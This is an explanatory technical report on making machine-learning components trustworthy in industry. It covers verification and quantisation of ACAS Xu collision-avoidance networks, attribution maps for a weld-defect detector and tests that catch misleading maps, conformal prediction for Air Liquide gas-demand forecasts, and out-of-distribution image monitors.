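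A common language also helps engineers account for image rescaling, which is easy to overlook. Software often rescales an image before passing it to the network, and the network's file may not include that step. If the software divides every pixel value by 0.25, a change of 0.01 in the network's input corresponds to a change of only 0.0025 in the image. An engineer who overlooks this and proves robustness for ε = 0.01 has covered a quarter of the intended range. In CAISAR, the engineer can write the rescaling into the specification.

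### Building robustness in

Some methods guarantee robustness by design, so no separate proof is needed afterwards. Braunschweig and colleagues list two among the programme's proposals, both from research outside it. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does. If such a detector marks a weld as defective when its score is above 0, and the score is 0.6, no change to the image smaller than 0.6 can reverse the decision (the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. With two classes, noise of standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the copies giving the winning answer, the decision is safe against changes smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution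 function. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, that is about 0.32. In practice *p* is an estimate, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and running the network hundreds of times per image takes time. Both methods could also make a weld detector less sensitive to fine cracks, since a crack may itself be a small change to the image.

### Fitting a network into an aircraft

A component in an aircraft or a car has to run on a small on-board computer. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* lists the constraints the programme's researchers worked with, including size, weight, power consumption, response time, reliability and cost. Engineers usually look for a suitable combination of hardware and software through past projects, analysis and, above all, experiment. The institute's summary gives no measurements.

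ACAS Xu needs at least 4 GB of memory, even after its designers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center. A recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB. In a talk at the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, Pagetti (2023) said that replacing the table with neural networks reduces the memory needed from 4 GB to 3 MB.

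Quantisation makes a network smaller still by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Engineers choose a step and round every number to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3, and the computer stores only the whole number 3. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the space of the usual 32-bit number, and many small processors can calculate with it faster and with less power.

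Rounding a network's weights changes the network, so a proof about the original does not apply to the rounded version. Suppose one output is *y* = 0.26*x*, with *x* between 0 and 5. Its maximum is 1.3, so a verifier can prove that *y* never exceeds 1.4. After rounding, the output is 0.3*x*, which reaches 1.5 and breaks that limit. Real networks contain thousands or millions of such roundings, and although some of the errors cancel out, engineers cannot assume that they will.

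A smaller gap of the same kind exists even without quantisation, because most proofs treat a network as exact mathematics, whereas computers round the result of each calculation. PyRAT can allow for the worst possible rounding, but only on an ordinary processor. It loses this guarantee on a graphics processor, which it needs for large image networks. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) avoid the problem for ACAS Xu by rounding the inputs instead of the weights. That leaves a finite number of input combinations, so they can run every one on the target software and check the answers directly. This is practical for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for photographs, which have far too many.

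### Using the network only where the proof holds

CEA and Airbus dealt with quantisation by verifying the 8-bit ACAS Xu networks themselves. As Lemesle and colleagues explain, the quantised networks still did some of their arithmetic in floating point, so CEA had to extend PyRAT to represent the conversion to integers. Airbus then built a hybrid system that uses a network only where PyRAT has verified it.

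The design follows one that Damour, de Grancey and colleagues published in 2021 in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes, using the values at which the original table has entries. A simplified version with fixed aircraft speeds has 304,000 boxes.
2. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that every advisory the network can give is one that the table allows there.
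3. Wherever the proof fails, the engineers keep that part of the table, known as the safety net. In flight, the software first checks whether the current situation falls in one of these boxes. If it does, the table supplies the advisory, and otherwise the network does.

The network therefore doesn't have to be perfect, since a worse one only makes the safety net larger. In a study, researchers at the German Aerospace Center built a similar system for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. The networks matched at least 97% of the table entries, and the whole system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller than the table for vertical ones. The researchers checked every table entry instead of using boxes, so their guarantee applies only to those points, not to the situations in between.

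Matching the table is also a strong argument for certification, because the table is the specification. But it guarantees only that the hybrid is as safe as the table. Without a safety net, even a network that satisfies many separate properties can be dangerous, because each advisory changes where the aircraft will be at the next one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines whole sequences of advisories together with the aircraft's movement and finds cases where the early networks fail.

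The approach is harder to apply to welds because no table lists the right answer for every possible photograph. The closest equivalent would be to accept an OK only when a verifier has proved it robust, and to send all other welds to the operator. PyRAT is still too slow for that, judging by its results on the much smaller CIFAR-100 pictures.

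## Explaining decisions and measuring uncertainty

A weld detector can be accurate and provably robust to small changes yet still base its output on something irrelevant. If most of the defective welds in the training data came from one workstation, the network may learn to recognise that station's clamp instead of the defects. Attribution methods help engineers notice this by scoring how much each part of an image contributed to the output.

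### Finding the parts that matter

The simplest method is occlusion. Take a photograph of a weld that the detector marks as KO with a score of 0.92:

1. Cover a small square in the top left corner with plain grey.
2. Run the detector again and record how far the score drops.
3. Move the square along and repeat until it has covered the whole picture.
4. Draw a map that colours each position according to its drop.

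With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and squares of 32 by 32, this takes 49 runs. If covering a pore (a small gas hole in the metal) lowers the score to 0.31, that square gets 0.61. Squares that make no difference get zero, so the map shows a bright spot on the pore.

Now suppose that the weld has two pores and that either is enough for a KO. Covering one leaves the other visible, so the score doesn't drop and the map shows nothing. Three other methods deal with this by hiding several parts at once:

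- **RISE** covers the image with many random masks. A part's importance is the average score over the images in which it was visible.
- **LIME** divides the picture into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from the visible segments. Images closest to the original count most in the fit.
- **KernelSHAP** fits a similar sum but weights the images differently, to approximate Shapley values. These come from game theory and give each segment its average contribution over every order in which the segments could be revealed.

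If the score is 0.1 with both pores hidden and 0.9 with at least one visible, the methods give these results:

| Method | Importance of each pore |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 |
| RISE, with each part visible half the time | 0.9, against 0.7 for a part that makes no difference |
| LIME | Between 0 and 0.4, depending on how strongly it favours images close to the original |
| KernelSHAP | 0.4 |

Each pore's Shapley value is 0.4 because the first pore revealed adds 0.8, the second adds nothing, and each pore comes first half the time.

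All four methods need only the detector's outputs, so they also work on bought components. Other methods need access to the network itself because they use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Xplique, an open-source library from the Toulouse institute ANITI and the DEEL project, provides many attribution methods and metrics for comparing them. The programme tried it and a second library, GemsAI, on Renault's welds. Braunschweig and colleagues reported that the attribution maps showed the detector concentrating on one part of the weld. They expected such maps to help developers check a model, inspectors check individual welds, and quality managers decide whether to trust the system.

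By then the programme had tested about a dozen explanation methods and tools, and none fully met the needs of users, designers and certifiers. Braunschweig and colleagues don't give results for each method, but the needs clearly differ. An inspector wants to find the defect quickly, while a certifier needs evidence that the map reflects what the network does.

### When a convincing map is wrong

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) studied how to test for this in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. The work involved CEA but had funding from outside the programme. The paper defines a map as correct if it matches the network's behaviour, stable if it is similar for similar images, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. If a detector relies on the clamp, a correct map would highlight the clamp and seem implausible, while a map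 centred on the weld would seem plausible but be incorrect.

The researchers compared seven real methods with two fake ones, using 50 photographs with records of where people had looked. One fake method put a bright blob in the middle of every picture, and the other marked everything except one corner as important. Neither used the network, yet the blob matched people's gaze better than five of the seven real methods did.

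The deletion test separated both fakes from the real methods. It blacks out pixels from the most to the least important and tracks the network's score. If the map is correct, the score should fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. The real methods had areas between 3.8 and 14.2, while the fakes had 15.9 and 24.3. However, a photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because an important part is missing.

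Other tests were easier to fool. One keeps the parts that the map marks as important, hides the rest and measures the drop in the score. The fake that marked almost everything as important came first because almost nothing was hidden. A common stability test compares the maps for nearly identical images, and both fakes got perfect scores because their maps never change. The two fakes ranked lowest on a test proposed by Xu-Darme and colleagues, which uses each map to predict how the network's score will change nearby, then checks whether the predictions from neighbouring images agree.

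Among the real methods, those that best matched people's gaze tended to do worse on correctness (an average rank correlation of −0.48). This is weak evidence because there were only seven methods, but it is a good reason against choosing a map because a quality manager finds it convincing. Engineers can also test the decision directly by retouching the photograph to remove the pore and checking whether the answer changes to OK. They can then put the pore back, retouch the clamp and check that the answer stays KO.

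### Networks that compare with examples

Prototype networks make the explanation part of the decision. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes, each linked to a patch of a training photograph, such as a typical pore. It then measures how similar the patches of a new picture are to each prototype and adds up the similarities using fixed weights. For example, if a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to a known pore, weighted by 2, and 0.3 to a known crack, weighted by 1, its KO score is 1.9. An inspector can look at both training photographs and see how much each one contributed to the score. CEA's CaBRNet is an open-source library for building and evaluating these networks.

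The sum is exact, but the similarities are harder to inspect. The network calculates them from its internal features, so it may give two patches a high similarity score because of their lighting instead of the pore. To show which patch matched, the software also has to trace a coarse internal grid back to the pixels, which can produce errors, as an attribution map can. Prototype networks therefore need the same kinds of tests.

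### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or randomness in the data. Experienced inspectors may disagree about a blurred picture of a weld, for example, and more training data of the same kind will not resolve this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. It arises when a network is given a sharp picture of a seam type it was not trained on.

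Either kind of uncertainty can justify the answer UNKNOWN, but the remedies differ. A factory with many blurred pictures should fix its camera, while one with a new seam type should collect and label examples of it.

### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction measures a model's total error, whichever kind of uncertainty caused it, and works with any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside *n* calibration cases that the model did not train on:

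1. Run the model on the calibration cases and record the size of each error.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and take the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
3. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it, to get an interval.

With 99 calibration errors and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12, a forecast of 200 becomes an interval from 188 to 212.

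To see why this works, put the new case's error, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 old ones. Suppose that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of being the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. The true value therefore lies within the interval. In general,

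P(true value is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over calibration sets and new cases. The interval coverage (the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value) isn't guaranteed to be 90% for each customer or each type of weld, and it also varies with the calibration set. With 99 calibration cases, it typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

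### Rare defects and changing conditions

For a weld detector, conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of an interval. The set can contain OK, KO or both, and a set with both would correspond to UNKNOWN. But because defects are rare, a method that always gives OK would easily meet a 90% target.

The usual remedy is to calibrate separately on defective welds, so that the guarantee applies to them. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of defects are wrongly labelled OK requires at least 99 defective welds for calibration. A limit of 0.1% requires 999, but the challenge data contain only 500.

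Time series cause a different problem because the order of the observations matters. If a customer expands a factory, last year's forecasting errors may be much smaller than this year's, and intervals based on them will be too narrow. EnbPI, a conformal method for time series, replaces the oldest errors with the newest ones as results come in. Its guarantee is approximate and requires enough data and reasonably well-behaved errors.

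Adaptive conformal inference changes the working error rate after each result:

α(next) = α(now) + γ(α(target) − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.055, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate to 0.105. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), from outside the programme, recommends this approach for time series and adds a version that doesn't require choosing γ.

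Some variants also adjust the width to each case. Locally adaptive prediction divides each error by the model's estimate of the typical error for that kind of case. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, a customer with a typical error of 4 gets a margin of 6, and one with a typical error of 20 gets a margin of 30. Conformalised quantile regression uses the calibration data to correct the lower and upper limits that a model predicts.

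### Forecasting gas demand at Air Liquide

Air Liquide has to decide how much gas to produce and when to deliver it. Producing too much wastes energy and product, and producing too little can leave customers without gas. *Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction* (Mendil, Mossina and colleagues, 2022), a study from the programme, tested whether conformal prediction could give the company's dispatchers a reliable range for demand.

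The data covered seven years of weekly deliveries for 29 combinations of production site, product and customer, about 10,000 observations. The models forecast each week's deliveries from those of the previous four weeks, along with orders and holidays. The researchers made five datasets, covering three to seven years, and used the last year of each for testing. They aimed for prediction intervals that would contain the actual value 90% of the time.

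| Model | Conformal method | Interval coverage | Average width, as a share of the data's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (mean and variance) | None | 84.1% | 9.9% |
| | Locally adaptive | 88.0% | 11.9% |
| | EnbPI, adaptive version | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Gradient boosting (quantiles) | None | 81.4% | 10.7% |
| | Conformalised quantiles | 88.4% | 12.6% |
| Random forest (quantiles) | None | 85.0% | 9.8% |
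| | Conformalised quantiles | 89.3% | 12.4% |
| Gradient boosting (single forecast) | Split | 87.9% | 14.4% |
| | EnbPI | 87.8% | 12.8% |

Conformal prediction moved coverage closer to the target for all three models that already produced intervals, but it made the intervals 11% to 27% wider. No method reached 90% coverage on average, which is unsurprising since the data are not exchangeable. Coverage differed by less than two percentage points between the conformal methods, while a single method's coverage typically varied by two or three points between datasets. The table therefore doesn't show which conformal method has the best coverage.

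Standard EnbPI gives every customer's interval the same width. Its intervals contained the true value 87.8% of the time overall, but about 98% for the ten steadiest series and only about 75% for the ten most volatile. A dispatcher who relied on the overall figure would expect the intervals to miss about 12% of the time, but for the most volatile customers they would miss about 25%. The adaptive methods reduced this difference between customers but did not eliminate it.

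Mendil and colleagues recommend conformalised quantile regression as a simple starting point that companies should check on their own data. When they published, Air Liquide was starting an on-site trial of several weeks.

The same paper introduced PUNCC, an open-source Python library that adds conformal prediction to existing models. It has ready-made versions of the main methods, and users can also combine their own model, way of splitting the data and measure of error. The first version handled only numerical forecasts.

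### Boxes around objects

An object detector has to find an unknown number of objects, draw a box around each one and name it. After the programme ended, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues extended conformal methods to all three tasks in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). Their method first uses calibration images to set the minimum confidence for keeping a box. It then sets how much to enlarge the boxes and how many possible labels to give each object.

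They tested it on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With a 10% limit on the combined error in location and labelling, the measured error was at or below the limit, or very close to it, in virtually all experiments. Whether the output was useful depended on how the method paired predicted boxes with real objects:

| Pairing based on | Size of boxes (side length compared with the original) | Labels per object |
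|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.06 times | 44 |
| Label | 15 times | 1.04 |
| Both | 1.4 times | 8.7 |

Even the compromise gives almost nine possible labels per object, which is too many for most decisions. The guarantee also covers only missed or wrongly described objects, not false alarms. A weld inspection system using this method could therefore limit how many pores it misses, but not how many sound welds it sends to the operator.

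### Spotting unfamiliar images

Conformal prediction does not detect when a new image is unlike the calibration data, and some of these images, such as those taken through a lens with a fingerprint on it, also pass the ODD checks. As part of the programme, researchers at CEA developed a detector for such images that uses signals from inside the network.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, by Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier, describes an early version of the monitor, from 2023. The software runs the same image through part of the network 32 times, randomly switching off blocks of internal features each time. Each run produces a slightly different list of internal values, and the software measures their spread using entropy. Unfamiliar images can have an unusually large spread or an unusually small one, which is a sign of overconfidence. Because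 a simple threshold would miss the images with a small spread, the monitor learns which entropy values are typical of normal and abnormal images, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which group a new image probably belongs to.

The researchers tested this on pictures from car cameras, some with dirty lenses. The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it would rate a random dirty-lens image as more abnormal than a random clean one 94.6% of the time. A more conventional method, which measures how far the internal values are from their usual average, achieved 0.769.

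But the test set had only 120 images, and the monitor had learned from 140 examples of dirty lenses. The result is hard to apply to unexpected faults, because a factory has no examples of them. In research outside the programme, De la Jara and four co-authors (2025) found that a network's intermediate layers contain varied signals of unfamiliar inputs, and developed a way to choose the most useful layers without training.

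*Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection* (Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues, 2024), the programme's own follow-up, extended the approach from labelling road scenes to image classification and object detection. It reports that the method performs about as well as the best existing ones and needs less computing than other methods based on repeated or probabilistic predictions. CEA now includes the method in an open-source library, *RunIA-core*, which also has tools for detecting false statements by language models.

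A monitor is only useful if the system can respond safely. On a weld line, the system can send the part to an operator, but a drone has to act immediately. Arnez's thesis, *Deep neural network uncertainty runtime monitoring* (2023), is about automated navigation, where one network's output often becomes another's input. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* that such systems typically ignore how uncertainty passes between the networks, so a later network may treat a doubtful result as certain. In a separate European project, COMP4DRONES, CEA (2023) used rules about the networks' uncertainty over time to decide whether a drone should continue, hover or land.
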